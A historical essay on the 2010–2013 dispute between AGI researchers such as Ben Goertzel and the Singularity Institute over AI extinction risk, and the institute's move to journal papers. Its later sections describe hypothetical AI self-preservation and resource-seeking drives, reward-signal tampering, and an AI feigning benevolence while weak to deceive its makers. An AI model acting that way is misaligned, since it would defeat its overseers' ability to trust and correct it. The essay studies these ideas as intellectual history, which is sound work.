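# AGI researchers' criticism and the Singularity Institute's turn to academic argument, 2011 to 2013

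## Ben Goertzel's 2010 complaint and the dispute behind it

The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit founded in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. It later focused on the risks of superhuman AI, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, and many people around it believed that a machine much more intelligent than humans would very probably wipe out humanity unless its designers first worked out how to make it safe. Between 2010 and 2013, a few researchers who hoped to see such machines built publicly argued with the institute about this. Ben Goertzel complained in October 2010 that nobody had ever set out the argument. Luke Muehlhauser, whom the institute hired in 2011, agreed with him, co-wrote papers on the basics, and published dialogues with Goertzel and the researchers Pei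 Wang and Bill Hibbard. In those dialogues, the institute's case came to depend on two theses about intelligence and goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had stated.

Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard belonged to the small community that studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to handle the range of problems that humans can. Most AI research had narrower aims. In Dambrot's interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), Goertzel gave the examples of military scheduling, finding documents online and playing chess. Engineers fit each such system to one task in a well-defined environment, whereas the builder of an AGI has to consider a much broader set of tasks and environments. Goertzel and Wang organized a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and Stan Franklin chaired the first AGI conference in Memphis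 in 2008, according to the tribute *In Memoriam Stan Franklin (1931–2023)*. The three critics held different views. Wang held that all real intelligence works with too little knowledge and too few resources. Hibbard had argued as early as 2002 that governments should regulate AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) call his proposal careful but doubt that any government would manage it.

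Much of the dispute concerns what an AGI would try to do, which both sides describe with a few terms from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent with one tries to get the highest score it can. A chess program might score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Winning is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only because it helps the program win, so a good program will give up its own queen when that wins faster.

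Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose design keeps its goals reliably good for humans. A hard takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability, in which an AI improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The speed matters because a faster rise leaves people less time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Goertzel's ties to the institute

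Goertzel spoke at the institute's Singularity Summits and served as one of its advisers. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente LLC, jointly gave seed funding to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. During that period he held the title of Director of Research at the institute, but he wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. His involvement shrank after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. After the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

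By the time he made his complaint, Goertzel had talked with the institute's staff for years and had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He also had a stake in the answer, since the institute's supporters thought projects like his OpenCog would end in disaster.

On 10 October 2010, Goertzel posted a budget on the same blog for building an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general intelligence of a small child. He estimated that it would take 33 people five years and cost about $25 million. Readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with accusations that creating an AGI without proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone, and some hoped that OpenCog would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought that this commenter probably had no direct connection with the institute, but others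 made similar comments, and more wrote to him privately. Other people emailed to ask what he thought of the institute's position, and he answered with a long post on 29 October.

The argument was about what work like Goertzel's might lead to. The machines were still modest. Goertzel told Dambrot the following year that his laboratory in China kept its robots in a small fenced-off area with some toys, because each one cost $15,000 and tended to fall over.

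### The Scary Idea and its premises

Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The wording was his own, and he offered it as a fair approximation of a claim that different people stated differently. He agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. But he did not accept that this outcome was "highly likely", and he rejected the demand for proof that a design is safe.

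The post runs together three complaints that call for different answers. Nobody had written the argument down, its premises looked doubtful or false, and the proof of safety that it demanded looked out of reach. Because he could find no written version, Goertzel assembled one himself from conversations and scattered posts. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
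2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with a roughly human value system is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for human values.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

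Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows if one accepts the premises. It depends mainly on how likely a hard takeoff is and how likely that takeoff is to end badly. The claims about random minds and fragile values are reasons to expect the bad outcome. Let h be the probability that an AGI without a safety proof undergoes a hard takeoff, and d the probability that such a takeoff ends humanity. The chance of extinction by this route is h × d. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81, which is high enough to call "highly likely". If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, which would be an appalling risk but falls well short of the Scary Idea. Goertzel gave no figures of his own, but most of what he wrote about the premises is compatible with a risk of that size.

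Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He wrote that nobody yet understood how breadth of intelligence relates to depth of empathy. He thought it possible but not certain that enough real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe that discourages crushing other sentient beings.

Readers of LessWrong, the group blog on rationality that Yudkowsky had started, took up this point in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), their discussion thread on the post. One argued that intelligence beyond a certain level requires empathy, because an agent without it misses out on long and profitable cooperation. Others asked what humans could offer a superintelligence, and how much empathy the commenter felt for an *E. coli* bacterium. Someone brought up comparative advantage, the economists' result that even a party who is better at everything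 can gain by trading. Another replied that this result assumes the stronger party cannot turn its trading partner into something more useful, which a superintelligence might be able to do with the matter in human bodies. This objection seems right as far as it goes, since the gains from cooperation give a very powerful agent a reason to be kind only as long as it benefits from kindness.

A commenter under *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson's response to the post, gave a more mechanical reason for doubting that intelligence brings good goals. One can easily sketch a machine that stores its goal in one place and solves problems in another. A pocket calculator already has that layout, and the commenter saw no barrier to enlarging the problem-solving part indefinitely without changing the goal. To support his hope about connectedness, Goertzel needed a reason why this would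 fail in practice, and in 2010 he could offer only a possibility.

Goertzel was firmer about the fragility of value. He judged human values fairly robust because they have changed over time, already take many forms, and will probably go on changing alongside AGI and other technology. A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread objected that this misses the main worry of the institute's supporters, which was that putting a roughly human value system into a machine correctly in the first place is hard, and that most AGI programmers underestimate how hard. The objection has force, because the survival of values through centuries of change among humans, who all share much the same kind of brain, is little evidence of what happens when a programmer leaves something out of a specification. Later in the same post, Goertzel called human value nebulous, fuzzy and ever-shifting, and said that people grasp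 it mostly through experience and empathy. He used the point against formal proofs of safety, but it is also a reason to expect mistakes in any written list of values. He argued that nobody should write such a list, because an AGI would learn values best by living among people.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate its odds. He considered it very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. Hanson partly agreed. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* he was "pretty skeptical" that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he expected the world economy to speed up greatly and suddenly, most future intelligence to run on machines, and competition to produce creatures with values unlike ours. In that sense he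 called a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, and thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Someone could therefore share much of the institute's forecast and still reject its program. Goertzel was equally relaxed about changing values, but he wanted humans who preferred to remain human to have that choice.

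Goertzel had no strong sense of the likely outcome of a hard takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven AGI. He thought it would depend on features of the system that researchers would identify over years and decades of work with early versions.

The institute's supporters had an answer from ordinary programming that was not on his list. One of them argued in the *Ben Goertzel* thread that untested parts of a program nearly always contain bugs, because people are bad at predicting what complex programs will do, and that the same would be true of the part of a self-improving AGI that is supposed to keep it from killing everyone. A skeptic replied that by this reasoning every operating system upgrade should crash by default. A supporter answered that an untested upgrade does, and that nobody can safely test an AGI that might take off during the test. The skeptic thought it absurd that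 people could build an intelligent machine but not an enclosure to hold it, and suggested that the machine might repair its own bugs. Others pointed out that a machine with a mistake in its utility function would have no reason to see it as one.

This argument is better than the talk of random minds because it starts from how people actually write software. It shows that errors in an AGI's goals are likely. To show that extinction is probable, it must also show that the error would be lethal and that nobody could correct it in time. A hard takeoff would prevent correction, so the argument relies on a scenario whose odds Goertzel said he could not estimate. Another supporter in the thread claimed that the target is so small that anything short of a proof leaves almost no chance of a good outcome. This restates the conclusion more confidently without giving a new reason for it.

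### The missing argument

Some LessWrong readers found it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct the argument. One remarked that his version matched what they had been reading on the site all along. Others asked for a single link that set out the whole case, but nobody in the *Ben Goertzel* thread provided one. The nearest candidate was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. The reader who suggested it admitted that one paper could hardly hold the entire argument, and another who went through it reported finding little like what Goertzel had asked for. A self-described donor to the institute wanted a list of the main premises, with probability estimates and references to research by outsiders. He doubted that a few years' worth of separate lines of reasoning could justify asking people for most of their money.

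Regular readers could recognize the argument when Goertzel wrote it down, apparently having absorbed it from many posts over several years, but outsiders had no text in which to find the doubtful step. A correct argument can go unwritten for a long time, so the lack of a text doesn't show whether the Scary Idea is true, but it does affect how much confidence the institute could expect from other people. Goertzel pointed out that Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all knew the institute's perspective well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom's inclusion is notable because the institute later drew on his work. Goertzel later cited the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity as the standard of rigor he had in mind, and Muehlhauser conceded in their published exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), that no clear, formal argument for the view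 had appeared.

### Provable safety and GOLEM

Goertzel also objected to the proposed remedy, a proof that an AI would be safe. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he argued that "provably safe" could at best mean that safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Those assumptions include the laws of physics, which physicists revise from time to time. Something entirely outside the model might also intervene, such as, in his example, a race of aliens waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating us. The proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday notion of safety or friendliness into one. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a method in which a machine would work out what people would want in common when at their best, but Goertzel thought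 it incredibly infeasible. Goertzel and Pitt repeated these doubts in 2012 and added that such a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

Suppose one sets all this aside and asks only whether a machine could improve itself without drifting far from its initial goal. Here Goertzel had a design of his own, GOLEM, short for "goal-oriented learning meta-architecture". Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes its parts. A repository stores the system's past actions and internal states, along with information about its environment. A program called the Predictor takes a candidate program P, which might run the system next, and estimates how likely P is to lead to each possible future world W. A Goal Evaluator scores how well each world fulfills the goal. Roughly, then, each candidate receives the score

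score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W), summed over the possible worlds W,

where G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's mark for the world W. If G is simply 1 for worlds that achieve the goal and 0 for the rest, the score is the probability of success. A Searcher looks through the space of programs for high scorers, and a fixed Metaprogram puts the best one in charge. The Searcher can also look for a better Predictor. A hard-wired Tester judges candidates for that job by checking how well they would have predicted the events already in the repository.

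The program in charge can thus become far more capable over time, while the standard that selects it stays the same. Goertzel uses the term steadfastness for keeping the initial goals while radically improving in general intelligence. He argued informally that the design has this property in the version where nothing may alter the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator or the structure of the repository. His argument depends on good predictions. A steadfast machine would also keep its initial goal if that goal were badly written.

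In 2010 Goertzel called GOLEM a possible path to a provably safe AGI, and closer to one than anything the institute had made public. He also said that it was far too wasteful of computing power to build. He strongly suspected that high general intelligence on realistic hardware would require systems with a good deal of fundamental unpredictability. He was also unsure whether fixed goals were desirable. By 2021 he saw ethical and aesthetic advantages in an adaptive GOLEM, in which experience may change everything, because he found it peculiar to bind an advanced mind permanently to requirements written by much less advanced minds. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel returned to the problem and, as the title indicates, treated controlled change of goals as an alternative to stability.

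Doubts about whether an AGI can be proved safe are not evidence against the Scary Idea. If an AGI without a proof of safety is almost sure to kill everyone, and no such proof is possible, the sensible course is to build no AGI. Goertzel avoided this conclusion by rejecting the premises. He also believed that nobody would voluntarily halt technological progress, so he saw proceeding with care as the only realistic choice.

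### Building first, with caution

Goertzel proposed instead to learn the ethics of AGI by experiment. Researchers would build early-stage systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and study how they behave ethically as well as how they think. They would try to reach a solid theory from the results and from conceptual work. Humanity could then decide how to proceed with far better knowledge than it had in 2010. It might create a superhuman AI, pause development because of the risks, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people getting hold of early systems than about the systems themselves.

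Goertzel and Pitt set out this program in more detail in a journal article in February 2012. They gave up on guarantees and looked for ways to make a new AI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. Their nine suggestions included stable hierarchical goal systems, ethical teaching suited to the machine's stage of development, and early self-improvement that goes slowly and with close human involvement. They also advised developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, because they expected technical infrastructure to keep accumulating until people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Those odds would reassure hardly anyone at the institute, where the stake was the whole human species, but they look better if the alternative is a less careful group finishing first.

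Goertzel saw why the institute's supporters would refuse to experiment first. If an early system can undergo a hard takeoff, the experiment itself may cause the catastrophe. Whether to begin with theory or experiment therefore depends heavily on how early a hard takeoff could start, and neither side had evidence on that. One LessWrong reader described the problem as a U-shaped curve, because too little rigor ensures disaster and too much ensures that somebody less rigorous finishes first. Another proposed in the *Ben Goertzel* thread that researchers build AIs with strict limits, never let them run improved versions of themselves, and set them to work on the safety proof. That would have kept the institute's requirement for a safety proof but dropped its rule against building anything before having one.

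### The random mind at Rutgers

Goertzel had also put his question to the institute's staff in person. In 2010 he and his father taught an online course on the singularity at Rutgers University, with Anna Salamon of the institute as a guest lecturer. The account comes only from Goertzel, who gave it in March 2012 and warned that he was paraphrasing. As Muehlhauser and Goertzel record it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When Goertzel asked for an argument, she answered that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds has effectively zero chance of being friendly to humans.

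Goertzel replied that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He and others meant to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, though it would be more inclined than a human to act rationally on its goals. They would then raise it with care and integrate it into society.

The reply is logically sound. The term "random mind" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how probable each possible mind is, and even then those probabilities give only the share of friendly minds in the whole space. The dispute is about the share among minds that people build to be friendly, which could be far higher. Programmers write working programs every day, even though random strings of characters almost never form one. They also write many faulty programs, and find the faults by running them. The random-mind argument shows that friendliness is unlikely to arise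 by luck. Goertzel's plan for a caring upbringing did not settle the further question of how close a goal system that looks friendly would come to one that is.

In 2012, a reader commenting on the Muehlhauser and Goertzel dialogue made the case without assuming a mind drawn at random. The reader argued that a hard takeoff makes the AI enormously powerful, and that at some point its goals become permanent. Unless those goals include every value that matters to humans, the result is horrible, and the AI is unlikely to arrive at human values by itself. On this version, even builders as well-meaning as Goertzel could cause that result by leaving out one of those values before the goals became permanent.

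Goertzel recalled that when the argument about random minds did not persuade him, Salamon fell back on arguing that he had to admit the risk was not zero, and that with stakes so high it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had been through much the same exchange with Tom McCabe and Michael Anissimov, two advocates of the institute's view, and years earlier with Yudkowsky, Vassar and Emerson. He thought it intellectually dishonest to confidently predict near-certain doom and then defend only a platitude.

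The milder claim can still support considerable caution. One participant in the *Ben Goertzel* thread compared it with the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change, which holds that deep uncertainty about extreme disasters can make the expected losses unbounded. The participant objected that uncertainty alone would equally justify spending everything on defending against murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners. Someone replied that the case for caution really rests on future generations. If one counts everyone who might ever live, even a small chance of extinction outweighs large sacrifices today, although many different risks then compete for the same effort. On either view, one must also consider the harm done by waiting. Goertzel thought that harm was great, since people die every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure. In answer to the commenter who had brought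 up the Holocaust, he wrote that anyone who held back beneficial AGI over speculative fears was killing his grandmother.

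## Luke Muehlhauser's program of journal papers, 2011 to early 2012

In March 2011, about five months after Goertzel's complaint, Luke Muehlhauser posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong. He was a blogger with a background in the philosophy of religion, and arguments by Yudkowsky, Chalmers and the statistician I. J. Good had persuaded him to take the singularity seriously. He did not yet work for the institute, but it had accepted him as a visiting fellow, and he had quit a job in IT to write about Friendly AI. He said he had never published in a philosophy journal and was passing on advice from people who had.

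By then Muehlhauser had read about 80% of the literature in machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically. He thought the field had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which he said had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years. Outside journals, Yudkowsky had a chapter in a 2008 Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, and Carl Shulman, then a volunteer, had contributed to the proceedings of a conference on computing and philosophy.

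Muehlhauser gave five reasons to publish. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more if it produced the latter. Its views would look less like those of a cult. Its staff would spend less time on questions such as why one can't just program an AI to maximize human happiness, because they could give people a short, well-referenced answer instead of dozens of interdependent blog posts. Capable outsiders who had never heard of Yudkowsky might start working on Friendly AI. Journal articles would also invite criticism, some of it valid.

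Muehlhauser added the reason about criticism to his post after a commenter suggested it as the main purpose of any publication. It is also the reason closest to what Goertzel wanted. When Muehlhauser recalled the post nine months later, he listed only the other four. He and Goertzel had noticed the same gap, but Goertzel thought the institute had never made its argument, while Muehlhauser thought it had good arguments written in a style that academics would not read.

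### Recasting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

To show what journals would require, Muehlhauser imagined himself in 2004, helping Yudkowsky rewrite his paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". They would first have placed it among the roughly two dozen existing works on designing an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, then gone through Yudkowsky's vocabulary term by term.

Yudkowsky had introduced the word "volition" with an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. You guess wrong and decide to take box A, but your volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, which holds the diamond. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. You desire the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and you are mistaken about the means. Philosophers have also written extensively about "informed desires", or what people would want if they knew all the facts.

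Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to work out what we would wish if we were more the people we wished we were and "had grown up farther together". Muehlhauser objected that this is different from correcting a mistaken belief. Telling you where the diamond is changes which box you choose but not your ends, whereas a different upbringing might leave you with no interest in diamonds. Yudkowsky called both "extrapolation". Philosophers distinguish them for good reason, since a machine that predicts changes in people's ends also needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and said he had left it out because the paper did not go into that much detail.

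Other changes affected only the wording. Yudkowsky wrote of "spread" and "muddle" where a philosopher would write of uncertainty and inconsistency. But the example suggests that the exercise could do more than make the institute look respectable. Muehlhauser classed Yudkowsky's proposal as an "idealized preference" theory of value. Philosophers had raised many objections to such theories, which the paper neither cited nor answered. One reader of the post searched for the term and found that some of their own objections to Yudkowsky were standard ones. Muehlhauser did not know whether Yudkowsky could answer the standard objections.

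### The case against journals

Yudkowsky was doubtful. In the comments he suggested that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would have to write a separate essay to explain the ideas to people who actually wanted to understand them, including philosophers. He had tried one of the papers on informed desires that Muehlhauser recommended and given up after a couple of pages. He conceded that "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" needed rewriting and that Bostrom wrote clearly, but said the real audience was the general public and "competent AGI researchers", not philosophers. Muehlhauser answered that AGI researchers read journals such as *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which expect the style he had described.

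Muehlhauser soon changed his mind about journals. He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011, and on 10 April he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise, and must get past biased reviewers and an aversion to novelty. Papers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had put on their websites seemed to him to have had more influence than the printed versions. He added that it was easier to influence established academics by working with them, as Shulman was doing.

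Several readers disagreed. One wrote that peer review usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one, and that it stops authors from misrepresenting other people's positions or citing only the literature that suits them. Readers from other fields rely on reviewers to catch such faults, which specialists can catch for themselves. Another reader suggested that the Singularity Institute leave journal papers to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. A third had just read a Rutgers philosophy dissertation whose introduction named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as its three inspirations. Yudkowsky's unreviewed work had evidently reached at least one academic philosopher, but this reader still favored publishing in mainstream venues.

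In December 2011 Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that journals delay publication by four months to two years, and that authors spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences after they have worked out the main ideas. He offered the Polymath Project as a faster model. In that project, the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers invited anyone to help solve a hard problem on his blog. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had almost certainly solved a harder problem than the one he had started with. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had made similar progress in decision theory, though not quite as fast.

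The comparison suits decision theory better than it suits the Scary Idea. Mathematicians can check each step a stranger proposes, so they can sort through many comments quickly. They have no such check for the probability that a superhuman machine would kill everyone, and LessWrong users had already discussed that question at length without producing an argument that satisfied Goertzel.

By June 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He said so in reply to a LessWrong member who had listed the faults of academic papers as a forum for discussion, including their slowness and the limits that academic conformity puts on what an author can say. Muehlhauser agreed that journals impose such limits, and he noted that nearly all work on Friendly AI took place in conversations, on mailing lists and in forums. But he still found papers useful, because busy scientists look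 for peer review when they decide what to read, and because the format forced him to write more clearly and to give references that a reader could check. By contrast, he said, every other paragraph of a well-known online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could be interpreted in five different ways. This defense is much closer to Goertzel's complaint than the original post was, because it treats checkable arguments as valuable in themselves.

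### Hiring and first products

The institute hired Muehlhauser and Shulman as researchers at the end of the summer of 2011. Muehlhauser had already spent a few months there as an intern. By early November, within nine months of first contacting the institute, he was executive director. He acknowledged that his promotion had left the research team with one fewer member.

In the December video he estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". He thought the conceptual work was done and that the institute mostly lacked people who could turn blog posts, emails and its researchers' unwritten ideas into working papers. He planned for most of these to stay working papers, with the institute developing one for a journal only when that took little extra time. Muehlhauser took over the institute with a more modest plan than the academic program his March 2011 post seems to describe.

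Muehlhauser also wanted to tell mathematicians what they could work on, so he repeated several open problems from an interview he had given in September. One was how an agent can make the best decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the part that makes decisions. Another was how an AI can keep the same utility function when its basic picture of the world changes. For example, a machine whose goal is defined in terms of atoms needs a way to carry that goal over if it adopts a physics without them. A third was how designers can give an AI preferences about the outside world rather than just about its reward signal. A machine designed only to maximize the reading on that signal could do so by tampering with the meter.

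His essay "So You Want to Save the World" gathered research problems of this kind into a longer list. The list is useful to somebody who already believes that unsafe AI is a grave danger, but it gives a skeptic like Goertzel no new reason to believe it. The case for the danger appeared in two book chapters, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", on why goals that sound harmless may go wrong in a powerful machine, and "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import".

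### Chalmers's paper as the model

For an example of how to argue about superhuman AI, both sides looked to Chalmers. Goertzel cited his 2010 paper as the standard of rigor that the institute had failed to meet, and Muehlhauser counted Chalmers among the people who had convinced him. Chalmers took Good's old suggestion that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design still better ones, and turned it into a short deductive argument:

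1. Human-level AI will exist before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If AI more intelligent than any human exists, AI of vastly greater intelligence will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore AI of vastly greater intelligence will exist before too long, unless something prevents it.

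By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. A disaster or a decision not to build such machines might prevent any of the steps. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a skeptic has to reject one of them, which makes the point of disagreement clear.

But Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive, which Goertzel did not dispute, since he hoped to help build it. The Scary Idea also requires a premise about how likely such a machine is to be lethal. Chalmers discussed what values such machines might have, but his numbered argument does not cover harm. To match his standard on the point Goertzel disputed, the institute would have had to write out that part of the argument itself.

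### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote a chapter for a Springer volume on the singularity. The philosopher Eric Steinhart's list of the book's contents, headed *The Singularity Hypothesis*, places the chapter directly after the editors' overview, with a printed reply by Hanson. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that humans have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI this century, and that if they do, an intelligence explosion may well follow, in which AI fairly rapidly surpasses the abilities of all humanity. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

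The claims about human-level AI and the intelligence explosion correspond to Chalmers's premises, with more empirical detail and a shorter timescale. An earlier outline by Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the evidence. In early prehistory, they wrote, human infrastructure took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. After the invention of agriculture it took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds that much output every ninety minutes. They used these figures to show that the present pace of innovation need not last, not to prove that another speed-up is coming. They expected AI to move faster because software runs at whatever speed the hardware allows, people can copy, edit and test it easily, and an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements.

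Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* on LessWrong while the chapter was under peer review, and readers commented on these points. One doubted that copying would help research as much as the draft suggested, because copies of one mind share its blind spots. A billion Einsteins, for example, might all ignore quantum physics. A reader who had never seen an article on AI before found the discussion of Friendly AI compelling and scary, but could not see how the section on timing led to its conclusion that there was a significant probability of AI this century. Another objected to a sentence implying that humanity gets only one shot at safe AI. This reader wrote that programmers had already failed to build it a million times and survived. Only a terminal failure would rule out another attempt. Muehlhauser thanked the reader for a good catch. The correction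 helps Goertzel's case, because his plan to learn from early systems depends on surviving their failures.

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Optimization power is an agent's ability to bring about what it wants in many different situations, and the draft divided it by the resources used:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used.

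Dividing optimization power by resources keeps people from counting as highly intelligent just because they are rich. But it also means that an AI can become more capable and, by the definition, less intelligent. If doubling an AI's hardware raises its optimization power by half, the ratio falls to 1.5 ÷ 2, or three-quarters of what it was. Yet the draft counted extra hardware among AI's main advantages over humans. A reader noticed this problem and added that bacteria might come out smarter than people, since they achieve little but use almost nothing.

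The same reader proposed fixing this by treating the agent's brain or hardware as part of the agent and comparing agents that can choose from the same set of actions. By that standard, someone who bribes the examiner to get through a puzzle has used an extra option and shown no extra intelligence. Another commenter objected that the line between an agent and its tools is hard to draw. Cutting off a person's hands, for example, would make it harder to take notes and therefore to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands.

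It matters more to the dispute with Goertzel that the definition doesn't specify an agent's goals. An agent scores well if it achieves its goals with few resources, whatever those goals are. The link that Goertzel hoped for between intelligence and empathy could still exist, but somebody would have to discover it by studying real minds, because the definition can't show whether it exists.

Salamon and Bostrom had sketched most of the argument for danger in their outline. Many kinds of AI, if they begin improving themselves, will act to maximize some utility function. Designers find optimizing systems useful, and a system that tries to increase some quantity X will, other things equal, build more powerful systems that also increase X. Designers may choose the original goal as a convenient stand-in for what they want, so the first powerful AI could have somewhat haphazard goals. Whatever those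 goals are, the AI can usually pursue them better if it survives, keeps them intact, becomes more capable and gains resources, so these become instrumental goals. The AI could also rearrange the matter in humans and the natural resources they live on to suit its goals better. Salamon and Bostrom compared this to people who paved over forests "not because we hated trees" but because they had other uses for the land.

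This is a clear advance on the random mind that Salamon had presented at Rutgers, because nobody has to draw an AI at random. The goals go wrong through the ordinary practice of using a convenient measure in place of the real aim. It also bears on Goertzel's plan to study the ethics of early systems. Salamon and Bostrom warned that AIs with many different goals would imitate "safe benevolence while weak", in which case researchers would learn little from good behavior in the laboratory. But an AI has to understand a good deal about its makers before it can fool them this way, so Goertzel could reply that an artificial toddler would still be honest enough for researchers to learn something from it.

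The argument leaves open how likely the danger is. The danger depends on a lack of careful design, and Goertzel intended to design carefully. He and the institute disagreed about how much care is enough. The argument shows what a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal might do, but it does not show that well-meaning designers will nearly always get the goal wrong or that they will fail to correct it in time. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the section on AI drives built a lot of speculation on little evidence. Goertzel had given his own opinion of the chapter in his dialogue with Muehlhauser by the end of March 2012, when the preprint replaced the draft.

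### What prompted the papers

Goertzel complained in 2010 that nobody had written the argument down, and the institute wrote it down in 2011 and 2012, but the dates give only slight support to reading this work as a response to him. Salamon and Bostrom's outline went online in January 2011, two months before Muehlhauser's post and well before the institute hired him. The outline already had the finished chapter's main title and subtitle, and both versions open by describing AI systems "whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole".

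In between, Muehlhauser posted *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* in December 2011 under his username, lukeprog. A commenter protested that its first sentence, that humans may create human-level AI this century, conveyed very little, but the sentence remained almost unchanged. Muehlhauser did much of the writing, but Salamon had already begun the project when he joined.

The institute also faced pressure from outside AGI research. Early in 2011, probably in February, Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed several of its staff. They told him that Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia to improve its prestige and its engagement with other intellectuals. Karnofsky already accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted that the institute had the right team, and he saw few impressive achievements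 such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff replied that trying to publish in academic journals was one way of testing themselves. The institute had a budget of about $500,000 a year, and $250,000 of its previous year's income had come from the investor Peter Thiel alone, so the staff had good reason to care what a charity evaluator thought.

Muehlhauser's post fits this picture. He gives donors as his first reason for publishing and credibility as his second, and does not mention Goertzel's complaint. In the comments he names Goertzel as a leading AGI researcher and as someone who publishes in his own online journal. He also says the institute was already "pushing pretty hard" on the Springer volume. Another commenter says a handful of people on LessWrong had been calling for mainstream publication for a year or more, which would put the first calls before Goertzel's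 complaint.

Goertzel may still have influenced what the papers said. Salamon had heard him object to the random-mind argument in person in 2010, and the outline she co-wrote by the following January did not use it. No record shows that she changed her argument because of him, and the outline cites other sources. These include Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", a paper from the same year that described instrumental goals many kinds of AI systems would tend to develop.

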